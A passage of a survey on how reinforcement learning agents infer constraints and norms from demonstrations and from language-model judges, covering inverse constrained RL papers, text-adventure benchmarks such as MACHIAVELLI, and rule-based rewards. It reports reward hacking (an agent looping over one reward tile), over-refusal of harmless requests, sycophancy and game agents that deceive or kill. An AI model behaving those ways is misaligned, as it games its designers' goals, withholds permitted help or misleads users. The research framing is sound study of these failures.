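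The algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose there is a third, longer route with a return of −8 that no courier takes. Banning the lawn raises the average log-probability of a demonstration by 2.11. Banning the third route as well raises it by only another 0.018, because few couriers would be expected to take it even if it were allowed. Maximum likelihood alone would ban both. The algorithm instead stops once the gain from another ban falls below a threshold. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose, it bans the lawn and leaves the third route open.

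Ethics shaping penalises the ramp in the building where nearly everyone takes the steps. Knowing the task reward helps avoid this if the ramp takes much longer, because the reward already explains why few people use it. Assuming the ramp is prohibited then adds almost nothing to the explanation.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found the bans on a feature, an action and several states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move. False bans became less common with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold.

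They also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Instead of guessing the task reward, they estimated it from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle but also marked three free cells as forbidden. The same comparison could also work for social norms that hold only in some places. For example, one could estimate the task reward from walks across a playing field, then use walks around a formal garden to infer what people avoid there.

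### Replacing the list of bans with a neural network

Testing bans one by one is impractical for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network instead. For each state and action, the network gives a score ζ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its moves, so one forbidden move brings it close to zero. This score replaces the all-or-nothing condition in the earlier formula:

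P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z

If the detour has a score of 1, lowering the lawn's score from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the detour from 12% to 58%. Lowering the lawn's score to 0.01 raises the probability to 93%.

To fit the network, the algorithm follows the gradient of the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

gradient = average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's trajectories

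The agent's trajectories come from a policy trained under the current scores. The first term raises the scores of moves the demonstrators make, and the second lowers the scores of moves the agent makes. The terms cancel when the demonstrators and the agent make a move equally often. In the example, the lawn's score falls quickly while the agent crosses it 88% of the time, then more slowly as the agent stops crossing.

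Training alternates between two steps:

1. The agent trains on the task reward with a small limit on its expected cost, where a move costs 1 − ζ. The usual multiplier λ enforces the limit.
2. The network trains on the difference between the demonstrations and the agent's new trajectories.

The first step is slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the network several times for each policy. They reweight the old trajectories to account for the changed scores, and stop when the old policy and the one implied by the new scores differ too much. Performance was worse without these two measures.

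They also add a regularizer, a term that penalizes the network in proportion to 1 − ζ for each move. The network then forbids a move only if doing so explains the demonstrations well enough, so the term serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's threshold. However, both the regularizer and the gradient use only moves that appear in the demonstrations or in the agent's trajectories, so training doesn't directly set the scores of other moves.

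### Running robots and a racetrack

Anwar and colleagues used software demonstrators that obeyed the hidden constraint. In two experiments, a simulated robot earned reward for distance covered in any direction, and moving backwards was easier than moving forwards. The hidden constraint banned going back beyond position −3. The method was given 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a running robot with 18 state variables, and 45 for Ant, a four-legged robot with 113. On both robots, its agents learned to perform as well as the demonstrators, as did agents trained with an adapted version of GAIL, a standard imitation method. A simple classifier trained to tell demonstrations from unconstrained behaviour did much worse.

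The methods differed more when the researchers transferred the constraints to other agents. They retrained the Ant constraint on position alone and gave it to a simple Point robot whose reward was for circling at a distance of 10 units. They also gave the Ant constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs. Under the full method's constraint, both new agents reached the level of an expert. Under the constraints from GAIL and the simple classifier, they broke no rules but earned less than agents that ignored the rules altogether, even though a violation ended the episode. Those constraints evidently forbade too much. (What a learned constraint represents when the dynamics change is a question for a later section.)

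The remaining experiment tested reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. An agent on a track earned 3 points whenever it moved onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers wanted it to do clockwise laps, but an unconstrained agent earned more by stepping back and forth over one tile. Given one 200-step demonstration, the method trained an agent that did the laps, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that the method can prevent reward hacking.

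The evidence for that claim is weak. The agent can only move clockwise or anticlockwise, and the demonstrator always moves clockwise. Banning the other action stops the cheating, but it also leaves the agent nothing to do except copy the demonstrator. The adapted GAIL also solved the problem. Still, the mechanism could be useful, because an agent that finds a loophole during training produces the trajectories that lower the scores of the moves involved.

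### The safest-looking answer forbids too much

Maximum likelihood estimation selects the strictest constraint that fits the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the algorithm may forbid any set of moves, the best solution is always to forbid every move that no demonstrator made. Scheutz and Little designed their procedure to do this. A parcel robot under such a constraint would stay off the lawn, but it also could not deliver to an address that no courier had visited.

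Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that a common training technique adds to the problem. Agents often get a bonus for varied behaviour, which gives them some chance of reaching every state, so forbidding each unvisited state slightly improves the fit to the demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same task do not help much, because they tend to leave the same states unvisited.

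Kim and colleagues address this problem by using demonstrations of several tasks. In their example, a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. As in Glazer and colleagues' robot-arm study, the variety of tasks helps separate the shared norm from the individual tasks.

Kim and colleagues describe the learning process as a game. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses a cost function c and a multiplier λ:

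max over c and λ, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, r is the known task reward, and J is the expected total. The policy player chooses a policy to maximize reward minus cost. The constraint player chooses a cost function to assign a higher cost to that policy than to the demonstrator's. With several tasks, each task has its own reward and policy player, but all share one cost function.

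Suppose couriers going to the station avoid a lawn and a bridge, although crossing either would save time. The constraint player can forbid both based on this task alone. If couriers going to the museum use the bridge every day, penalizing its use would penalize them too, so only the lawn stays forbidden.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that an agent trained under the constraint the game produces earns at least as much as the demonstrator, and that its violations of the true rule exceed the demonstrator's by an amount that shrinks as the game goes on. The proof doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal. The learned constraint may still differ from the true rule in places that don't matter for the task.

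Identifying the rule everywhere takes far more demonstrators, because their proof needs as many as there are combinations of state and action. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions would need 400. Each demonstrator must be optimal and held back by the rule, and none can be a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider this goal too strong and prove a more practical result. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the learner has demonstrations of enough of them, agents on new tasks will on average be nearly as safe and successful as the demonstrators.

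They tested the game with an Ant robot in a simulated maze. Each of the ten tasks had a starting position on the left and a destination on the right. The learner could walk through walls. Only the demonstrators, again software agents, had trained with the walls' true cost. With data from all ten tasks, the learner's policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violation level within one round of the game. After more rounds, the learned constraint roughly reproduced the walls.

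Trained on data from one task, the network learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed, whether by averaging them or by taking the highest cost in each place. Each separate network can treat the routes from the other nine tasks as forbidden. When one network trains on all the data, a route from any task is evidence that the places along it are allowed.

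That advantage depends on the rule being the same for everyone. If the demonstrators include an ambulance crew that is allowed to drive across the lawn in an emergency, their crossing counts as evidence that couriers may cross it too, unless the designer adds the emergency to the state description.

### A budget for violations

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) allows for demonstrators who sometimes break the rule. In its example, a hard constraint limits every trip to 3 units of energy, while a soft constraint limits the average to 3 units. Suppose couriers cross the lawn on one of 20 trips. Scobee and Sastry's method would drop the prohibition because of that one trip. A soft constraint with a cost of 1 per crossing and a budget of 0.05 is consistent with all 20 trips, since their average cost is 0.05.

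The method fixes the budget in advance and learns the costs. Fixing the budget doesn't limit which constraints can be learned, because doubling both the costs and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged. The algorithm first finds the policy that earns the most task reward within the budget and adds it to a collection. It then adjusts the cost function to make the collected policies as costly as possible while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget. Policies that earn more than the demonstrators therefore end up over budget. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches the demonstrators' behaviour if only one policy earns their reward. The practical version simplifies the adjustment and loses this guarantee.

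They compared the learned constraints with the true ones in two grids and in two versions of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | Adapted GAIL | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
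| CartPole, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Anwar and colleagues' method did worse here than Gaurav and colleagues expected from its original results. They offer two explanations: the original tests used only simple rules with one condition, and the method may need careful retuning for each new constraint.

Gaurav and colleagues also used recordings of real traffic on German motorways to learn which combinations of speed and distance to the car in front are acceptable. Such a limit is closer to a social norm than a maze wall is. Their method assigned high costs to fewer of the situations drivers had been in than the other two methods did. This is a reasonable check for false prohibitions, but a constraint that forbade nothing would also pass it.

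### When a constraint reduces to a learned penalty

These neural methods nest three searches, for a policy, a multiplier and a constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the multiplier search is often unnecessary, because the multiplier λ and the cost c affect the agent only through their product. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 4 has the same effect as a cost of 4 with a multiplier of 1. If the network can represent every positive multiple of a cost function, the search over costs already covers every possible product.

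If the task reward and the costs are also weighted sums of the same features, the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm learns a penalty, adds it to the known task reward, and trains the agent on the total. (*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise asks whether a classic reward-learning algorithm can handle constraints.)

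Hugessen and colleagues compared the simpler approach with a later implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots. They added three measures to stabilise training, and the most useful was a term that keeps costs low on demonstrated moves. On all four summary statistics, the simpler approach earned significantly more reward before the first violation. On three of the four, it also had significantly fewer episodes with violations. Hugessen and colleagues caution that the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms and that results varied a lot between runs.

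In another test, 20%, 50% or 80% of the HalfCheetah demonstrations contained violations, but both methods produced agents that committed almost none. A single violation would have prevented Scobee and Sastry's method from inferring the prohibition. The neural methods can tolerate exceptions because they compare how often demonstrators and agents make each move. Most of the recorded moves may also have been compliant, since one bad step was enough for a whole demonstration to be counted as violating.

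Given this reduction, the couriers may not have been following an absolute rule. In the earlier example, they gave up 3 points to avoid the lawn. A learned penalty of 4 explains that choice, but it would not keep the robot off the grass when the parcel is urgent and the detour loses 13 points. Hugessen and colleagues note that a designer can use the learned function as a constraint in a new task by finding a new multiplier for it. Training would then raise the multiplier until the robot took the detour. But the demonstrations don't support this behavior, because the couriers only ever gave up 3 points and might have crossed the lawn to avoid losing 13.

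### Learning without violations

Anwar and colleagues' method learns prohibitions from an agent that violates them during training, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a hospital corridor. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use predicted violations instead. They train a dynamics model on the demonstrations alone, then use it to predict what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted slightly differently for a few steps. If the predicted outcome, including an estimate of the later reward, is better than what the demonstrator achieved, the algorithm treats the variation as a probable violation and raises its cost.

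Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is justified if the demonstrator's trajectory earns the most reward of all permitted ones. Any variation that would have earned more must then break the rule somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator could have chosen it. The proof does not identify which step broke the rule, so the algorithm spreads the cost over the whole variation. The proof also assumes perfect knowledge of the dynamics and future rewards, and the researchers don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice.

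In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden areas inferred by the new method and the true ones averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data but needs extra recordings of agents that may break the rule, averaged 0.43. In five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced the average number of violating steps by 35–97% relative to ICSDICE. On one Ant task, it averaged about 3 violating steps in 1,000, compared with about 88 for ICSDICE, though ICSDICE's results varied widely between runs. Average task reward rose in two of the five tasks, while the other three showed a trade-off between safety and reward.

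### When the assumed task reward is wrong

All of these inferences depend on knowing what the demonstrators were trying to do. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that researchers assume a known reward to narrow down the constraint. If that assumption is wrong, the agent can infer a prohibition from a detour that the demonstrators took for another reason.

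Suppose the five couriers took the detour to visit a café, which was worth 6 points to them. The detour's true return was then 2 instead of −4. With the correct reward, an unconstrained courier takes the detour 98% of the time, and banning the lawn raises the average log-probability by only 0.018, too little to pass the threshold. A designer who leaves the café out of the reward gets the original result, in which the ban makes the recordings 40,000 times as likely. The result is the same if the couriers never noticed the shortcut or were too lazy to look for one. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that if demonstrators perform poorly, their own method would learn constraints that make the poor performance look optimal.

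One of Zhang and colleagues' tests may show this effect. They gave the algorithm the form of the rule, a limit on how far back a robot could go, and used it to estimate the limit from one demonstration. The true limit was −3. The algorithm's estimate was −2.98 for HalfCheetah but −2.05 for the Ant, which forbids nearly a full unit of permitted ground. The Ant's demonstration also fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well.

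A false prohibition can be harmless as long as the task stays the same. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their demonstrators' actions, the learned constraints no longer matched the true ones exactly, but the trained agent earned more reward than the demonstrators and was just as safe. In their single-task game, the learned constraint always permits the demonstrators' own behaviour, so the agent can do at least as well as they did. A false prohibition causes harm when the robot gets a new task, such as delivering to a bench on grass that anyone may walk on.

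The method can also miss a real rule when following it doesn't reduce the known reward. For example, a delivery reward gives no points for picking flowers, so couriers lose no reward by leaving the flower beds alone, and their behavior gives no evidence of a rule. This causes no trouble during deliveries, but the robot may break the rule if someone later asks it to bring back a bouquet.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) estimates the demonstrators' rewards instead of taking them as known. It assumes that demonstrators fall into groups with different preferences but obey the same rules. The algorithm estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each group, fits the groups' preferences by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and then looks for bans that make everyone's behaviour more likely.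 It repeats these steps and considers bans only on places that no demonstrator visited. The designer has to choose the number of groups and list the features that demonstrators might care about.

They tested the method on small grids with 20 trajectories from software walkers. Half of the walkers preferred grass, half preferred rocks, and none could enter water. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues'. Separating the two groups contributed little to this advantage, since the average error over 50 runs was 0.0267 with a single group and 0.0233 with two. The advantage must come mainly from something else, perhaps from fitting the reward to the data.

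In the runs with two groups, about 13% of the inferred bans were false. In the researchers' illustration, the false bans were on ordinary tiles that neither group had any reason to visit. Estimating the reward also makes it hard again to tell norms from goals. The algorithm learned that both groups disliked water and, separately, that water was forbidden. Both were true of these walkers, but a strong enough dislike alone would have produced the same recordings.

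## Can a language model judge norm compliance while an agent trains?

The methods so far learn norms from evidence gathered in the agent's own environment, such as couriers' routes through a park or people's choices between pairs of episodes. This evidence is slow to collect, and a demonstration of good conduct shows little about how bad the alternatives would have been. A language model offers a faster source of norms because its training text includes a great deal of what people have written about conduct. A designer can describe a situation, ask the model whether an action is acceptable and use the answer as a norm score, without collecting evidence in the environment.

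The process has three steps:

1. A program describes the current state and a candidate action in words, for example, "A delivery robot is at the edge of a lawn. It drives across the grass."
2. The language model, which researchers call a judge in this role, returns a score for how acceptable the action is.
3. The training algorithm uses the score to change the reward, to change the probabilities of the agent's actions, or to veto the action.

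The same judgement can lead to different behaviour depending on the third step. Suppose the judge scores crossing the lawn 0.1 and taking the path 0.9, where 1 is fully acceptable. If the designer subtracts up to 4 points in proportion to unacceptability, the lawn's return falls from 10 to 6.4 and the path's from 7 to 6.6. The path now has a slightly higher return, so the robot learns to take it. If the designer instead multiplies the action probabilities by the scores, a robot that used to cross the lawn 90% of the time now crosses it half the time. A veto on any action that scores below 0.5 keeps the robot off the lawn.

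### A norm model trained on a comic strip

*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used a small classifier for an early version of this idea. Its examples came from *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so the examples are already labeled. The classifier reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic and 83% and 85% on two other kinds of text.

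In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used this classifier to guide agents in three small text worlds. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game. In Superhero World, the agent can stop a bank robbery by a short violent route or a longer peaceful one. In Clerk World, the agent stamps forms in a post office, and each time it helps someone, one form stops earning reward.

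Two of the agents trained on the task reward multiplied by a norm score. A third trained on the task reward alone but used the classifier to reweight its choice of action, which is called policy shaping. In the playground and superhero worlds, every agent reached the maximum task reward. The two agents with the multiplied reward almost always took the peaceful route to stop the robbery, and the policy-shaping agent took it more than half the time.

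In the post office, which was harder, the agents with a multiplied reward almost never helped anyone. Nahian and colleagues suggest that the norm reward was too small to make up for the lost task reward. The multiplication itself may be the cause, because an action with no task reward still earns nothing after multiplication, however considerate it is. The policy-shaping agent helped much more often, but its task reward fell to about 40% of the highest score observed.

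The policy-shaping formula has a similar weakness. It multiplies the agent's raw preference for an action by the norm score, and raw preferences can be negative. An action with a preference of −2 and a favourable norm score of 3 ends up at −6, so the agent becomes less likely to choose it. Adding the norm score instead of multiplying by it would avoid this.

The judgements also depended on wording. Crowd workers described each action, and the game picked one of three descriptions at random. When the researchers used one set of descriptions throughout, an agent in Superhero World strongly preferred the peaceful actions with two of the three sets. With the third, the classifier rated some of the actions the wrong way round, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent ones. On average across the descriptions, the classifier rated walking south as worse than beating an informant, and annoying teammates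 as better than politely asking the informant for help.

A classifier trained on a comic strip also learns the norms of a particular place and time. Nahian and colleagues say that their norms are Western and that some may be out of date. They point out that a designer could replace the classifier with one trained on another society's texts, but such collections are uncommon. A modern language model is trained on much broader data, but it may not have learned a rule that nobody has written down. Li and colleagues found that language-model agents facing invented local norms learned only from their own violations, not from watching others follow or break the rules, and that training barely helped. A language-model judge would have the same trouble with a park's local customs unless the designer put them in the prompt.

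### Penalties and vetoes in adventure games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used much larger worlds, 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling harmful and helpful actions, rating their severity from 1 to 3. Along expert routes through the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

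The researchers used these labels to evaluate agents. The norm model was RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on everyday moral judgements. Its input was only the word "I" followed by the action. This leaves out most of the scene, but whether "I take the painting" describes a theft depends on who owns the painting.

The agent used Q-learning. When the classifier scored an action above a threshold for immorality, the researchers subtracted 10 from its Q-value, which in practice vetoed the action. They compared this with subtracting 0.5 from the reward, and repeated both methods with the true labels in place of the classifier. The immorality figures are the total severity of harm to others in an episode, and completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

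| Norm model | How the agent used it | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Near-veto on actions | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True labels | Penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True labels | Near-veto on actions | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The near-veto with the classifier reduced immorality by 39% while barely lowering the score. The gap between the classifier and the true labels suggests that most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes. The classifier scored only 63.4% on a hard test of moral judgement, and today's language models are far stronger. The small loss of points is limited evidence that the near-veto preserves task performance, because none of these agents got far into the games, and an agent that could finish one would face choices they never reached. An expert earns every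 point with an immorality of 14.12, or 0.14 per percentage point of completion, compared with 0.52 for the agent with the near-veto.

Changing the reward and changing the choice of action also take effect at different times. A veto applies from the start of training, and the agents with the near-veto behaved better than the unguided agents throughout. A penalty changes behavior only after the agent has tried the action and been penalized, and a large enough task reward can outweigh it. But a penalty can reflect what the action led to, and the agent learns to account for it in earlier decisions.

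The robot at the fork in the park illustrates the last point. Turning towards the lawn is harmless, so a judge that scores one action at a time has no reason to veto it. If the robot was trained without the veto, it still values that turn at 10 points, so it heads for the lawn, meets the veto at the edge of the grass and has to go back. A 4-point penalty for crossing the lawn reduces that route's value to 6, below the detour's 7, so the robot takes the detour. Training with the veto in force can also prevent the wrong turn, because the robot learns that the lawn track is a dead end.

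Hendrycks and colleagues found the near-veto more effective, but the comparison was uneven. Subtracting 10 from a Q-value is a far larger intervention than subtracting 0.5 from a reward, and the paper doesn't report results for a larger reward penalty.

Another version subtracted an amount proportional to the classifier's score, without a threshold. Immorality rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%, because small, unreliable differences in the score now affected every choice. A different version used a classifier trained to predict how pleasant a situation is. It reduced total immorality less than the main classifier did, but the agent committed fewer of the most serious wrongs, with a score of 0.040 instead of 0.054. The kinds of wrongs the agent still committed therefore depended on what the classifier had learned to treat as bad.

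### The cost of asking at every step

Language models that judge norm compliance better are usually larger, and an agent may take millions of steps in training. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) wanted to use Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Running it at every step took too much compute, so they used it once, before training began.

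Their agent chooses from a short list of actions proposed by a language model about a hundredth of Delphi's size. They trained this smaller model on records of people and expert programs playing other games, weighting each action in proportion to 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the action is bad in that context. An action with a P(bad) of 0.9 thus had a tenth of the influence of a clearly harmless one. The smaller model learned to propose harmful actions less often, and the agent then trained on the task reward alone.

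On the same set of games, the average harm score was 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the near-veto of Hendrycks and colleagues and 2.35 for an agent with no norm model. (These scores ignore severity, so they are lower than those in the table.) Completion was 3.76%, compared with 3.39% for the near-veto and 3.48% with no norm model. Harm was 15% lower than with the near-veto. The 25% reduction that Ammanabrolu and colleagues report is in harm per unit of progress.

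When they added a penalty to the reward as well, completion dropped to 2.45% and harm rose to 1.53. They conclude that it is easier to teach an agent beforehand what not to do than to have it balance two signals during training. This may be right, but the penalty came from a smaller and presumably less accurate version of Delphi. It is also hard to explain why an agent whose proposals favoured actions that Delphi rated as bad had a harm score of 2.20, slightly below the agent with no norm model. The scores must depend on more than Delphi's ratings.

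Some uncertainty comes from the labels used to measure harm. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed 210 labelled situations to crowd workers, who agreed with the original label of good or bad 67% of the time and with the full label, including its target and severity, only 24% of the time. Pairs of workers agreed on good or bad in 83% of cases, but the study's agreement statistic implies that chance alone would produce about 76% agreement. The original labels ignored context, so breaking into a house counted as bad whatever the reason, whereas the workers had read the preceding 15 turns.

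### MACHIAVELLI and its trade-offs

In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, labelled for acts such as deception, killing and seeking power. The team also built an agent with an "artificial conscience", which uses a language model to predict harm and lowers the Q-values of harmful actions during training.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) retested that agent on ten of the games. An agent trained only for points earned 29.67% of the available points and had a violation score of 162, where an agent that moves at random scores 100. With the artificial conscience, the agent earned 27.65% of the points and its violation score was 106. The conscience reduced violations by about a third and points by 7%, but the agent still broke slightly more rules than the random one.

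Mujtaba and colleagues proposed a method that needs no retraining. Like the weighted-average orchestrator, it mixes two sets of action probabilities. One set comes from an agent trained only for points, and the other comes from a classifier for one kind of wrongdoing, such as killing. A weight α sets the classifier's share.

With α = 1, the classifier chooses every action. Targeting killing then lowered the killing score to 50, and targeting deception lowered the deception score to 65. Averaged over the targets, the total violation score was 95, but the agent earned only 11.9% of the points, no more than the random agent. With α = 0.5, it earned 15.6% of the points and had a total violation score of 100.

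On these totals, the artificial conscience seems to offer the better trade-off, since it kept nearly twice as many points with a violation score about 6 higher. The mixing method is more useful for reducing a specific kind of violation in an agent that is too expensive to retrain. The researchers also used it in reverse to undo much of the artificial conscience's training on deception and killing.

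Reducing one wrong can increase another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, perhaps because deception is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. Rare wrongs also produce many false alarms. The classifiers were about 89% accurate on average, but some acts, including killing, had only about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. At that accuracy, a classifier would flag over 20 harmless choices for every real killing it caught, and an agent that obeyed every warning would give up many good moves.

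More recent judges need no special training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used five judges built on Claude Haiku 4.5, each covering a different ethical concern. In one MACHIAVELLI game, its method reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% while keeping 76% of the reward.

### Five moral theories and one language model

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) address the question of which morality the judge should apply. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge each action from five standpoints: consequences, duties, virtue, care and social justice. Each standpoint gives a set of beliefs about which action is best, and the method combines the five sets into one score per action.

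The method comes from engineering, where it is used to merge readings from several sensors. It first measures how far each standpoint's beliefs are from the others' and gives outliers less weight. It then combines the beliefs with Dempster's rule. When all the beliefs concern single actions, this rule multiplies them and rescales the results so they add up to one.

If all five standpoints give one action 60% and its only alternative 40%, the combined score for the first action is 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or about 88%. That increase would make sense for five independent sensors, but here one language model produces all five judgments, so the same mistake about the scene can appear in each, and multiplying them makes it look well supported. Giving outliers less weight is also harder to justify for moral theories than for sensors, because a sensor that disagrees with the rest is probably broken,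 while a theory that disagrees may capture something the others miss.

Overconfident answers would make this worse. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues) points out that people are often very unsure about moral dilemmas, while language models tend to be overconfident. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argues that existing tests may miss such weaknesses because they mostly check whether a model's verdicts match people's.

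Dubey and colleagues first trained an agent on the task alone. They then fine-tuned it on the combined moral score, minus a penalty for moving away from its original policy:

r = moral score − λ D_KL(π ‖ π_task)

This formula doesn't include the task reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence penalty keeps the agent close to its earlier behavior, which usually preserves task performance, but the penalty doesn't measure whether the agent still completes the task.

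The experiments used smaller versions of Wu and Lin's tasks with babies and with elderly drivers' passengers, who here were grandmothers trapped in traffic. In the milk task, the fine-tuned agent avoided sleeping babies and comforted crying ones better than an agent trained on synthetic human feedback, but it did not always find an ideal path. The language model sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right and judged that waking it would be wrong, but still recommended going right because the milk was in that direction, even though going up would have brought the robot just as close. GPT-4o, a larger model, handled a similar prompt better.

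The text description of the scene also left out information, because the robot's state listed only the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby of the 11 in the room. A judge with that description cannot plan a route past several babies. A simple hand-written reward of +1 for comforting a baby and −1 for waking one did best in this task.

The results of the driving task favoured the language model. A hand-written reward of 400 points per rescue produced a car that rescued many grandmothers but kept changing lanes and hitting other cars. The agent trained on the language model's moral scores rescued fewer grandmothers, but more than the agent trained with synthetic human feedback. It still drove reasonably well, though it collided more often than the agent trained only to drive.

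The choice of prompt changed the norms considerably. The prompt based on consequences favoured staying in lane, and the agent trained with it rescued fewer people than the others. In the milk task, a prompt that simply asked the model to be "moral" led the robot to wake more sleeping babies and comfort fewer crying ones. Dubey and colleagues have not yet asked people whether they approve of the agents' behaviour, and they recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes activities.

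### Written rules as a graded reward

A language model agent's answers and tool calls are already text, so a judge can read them directly. Designers now often write the norms as a list of checks and turn the results into a reward. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) split a written policy into short statements about a response, such as that it criticises the user for asking. A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and these probabilities became inputs to the reward. The choice of grader mattered a great deal, and its prompts took several rounds of revision. *QA-LIGN* (2025) used 167 fixed questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

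Separate checks are meant to preserve information that a single overall verdict would lose. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that reducing a long statement of principles to a single number discards information, and that models trained this way often refuse harmless requests. Training still requires combining the checks into one number, but a designer can inspect and change each check first.

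Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied this to the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models, a long document on how Claude should behave. They turned it into 329 criteria and used the 89 that varied most in their tests or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scored candidate responses on each criterion and also ranked the responses as a whole. The researchers used a weighted sum of the scores as the reward, starting from the weights that best reproduced the model's rankings.

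They changed some of the scoring weights, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and fine-tuned three open models on those responses. This is supervised training, not reinforcement learning. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, so the designer could adjust the balance between the two but not eliminate the trade-off.

The separate weights also exposed a fault in the judge, because the fitted reward favoured sycophancy, which means agreeing with users because of their stated opinions. A single response can't reveal sycophancy, since the model might have given the same answer if the user had stated no opinion. Gaebler and colleagues therefore removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated new answers and checked whether the substance changed. Penalising such changes made the models much less sensitive to users' opinions,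 including on topics left out of training.

Even a judge with a clear rule can give poor scores. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) asked Llama 3 70B to score responses from 0 to 1 and got mostly 0, 0.5 or 1, which was too coarse to separate similar answers. The paper switched to a yes-or-no question and used the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" as the score. This also helped with irrelevant rules. When a rule on animal protection is applied to a question about cybercrime, for example, both probabilities are low, so the difference is close to zero. *SAVeR²* (2026) found that explicit scoring guidelines brought a judge's scores significantly closer to people's.

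Some recent systems use such a score alongside an ordinary task reward. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains agents that search the web and rewards them for correct answers to ordinary questions. On potentially harmful questions, a judge gives a safety score S of 0 or 1 and a helpfulness score H from 1 to 4, and the reward is S × H. A fully helpful but unsafe answer therefore gets 0, a bare refusal gets 1, and a safe answer with useful advice can get 4. Adding the scores instead would give the unsafe answer 4 and the refusal 2.

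*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) covers what private information one may share in a given setting, a norm closer to everyday manners. Training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced improper disclosures on a human-annotated benchmark while preserving the agents' usefulness.

These scores mostly apply to single responses, but an agent can do wrong through a series of steps that each look harmless. As with the care robot and the patient's consent, a judge can catch this only if the description includes the relevant history. *AgentLTL* (2026) instead checks an agent's whole record of tool calls against formal rules. Its reward is a weighted sum of compliance, the correctness of the final answer and similarity to a reference sequence of calls. With this method, somebody must again write precise rules, which language-model judges were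 supposed to make unnecessary.

### Robots and cars

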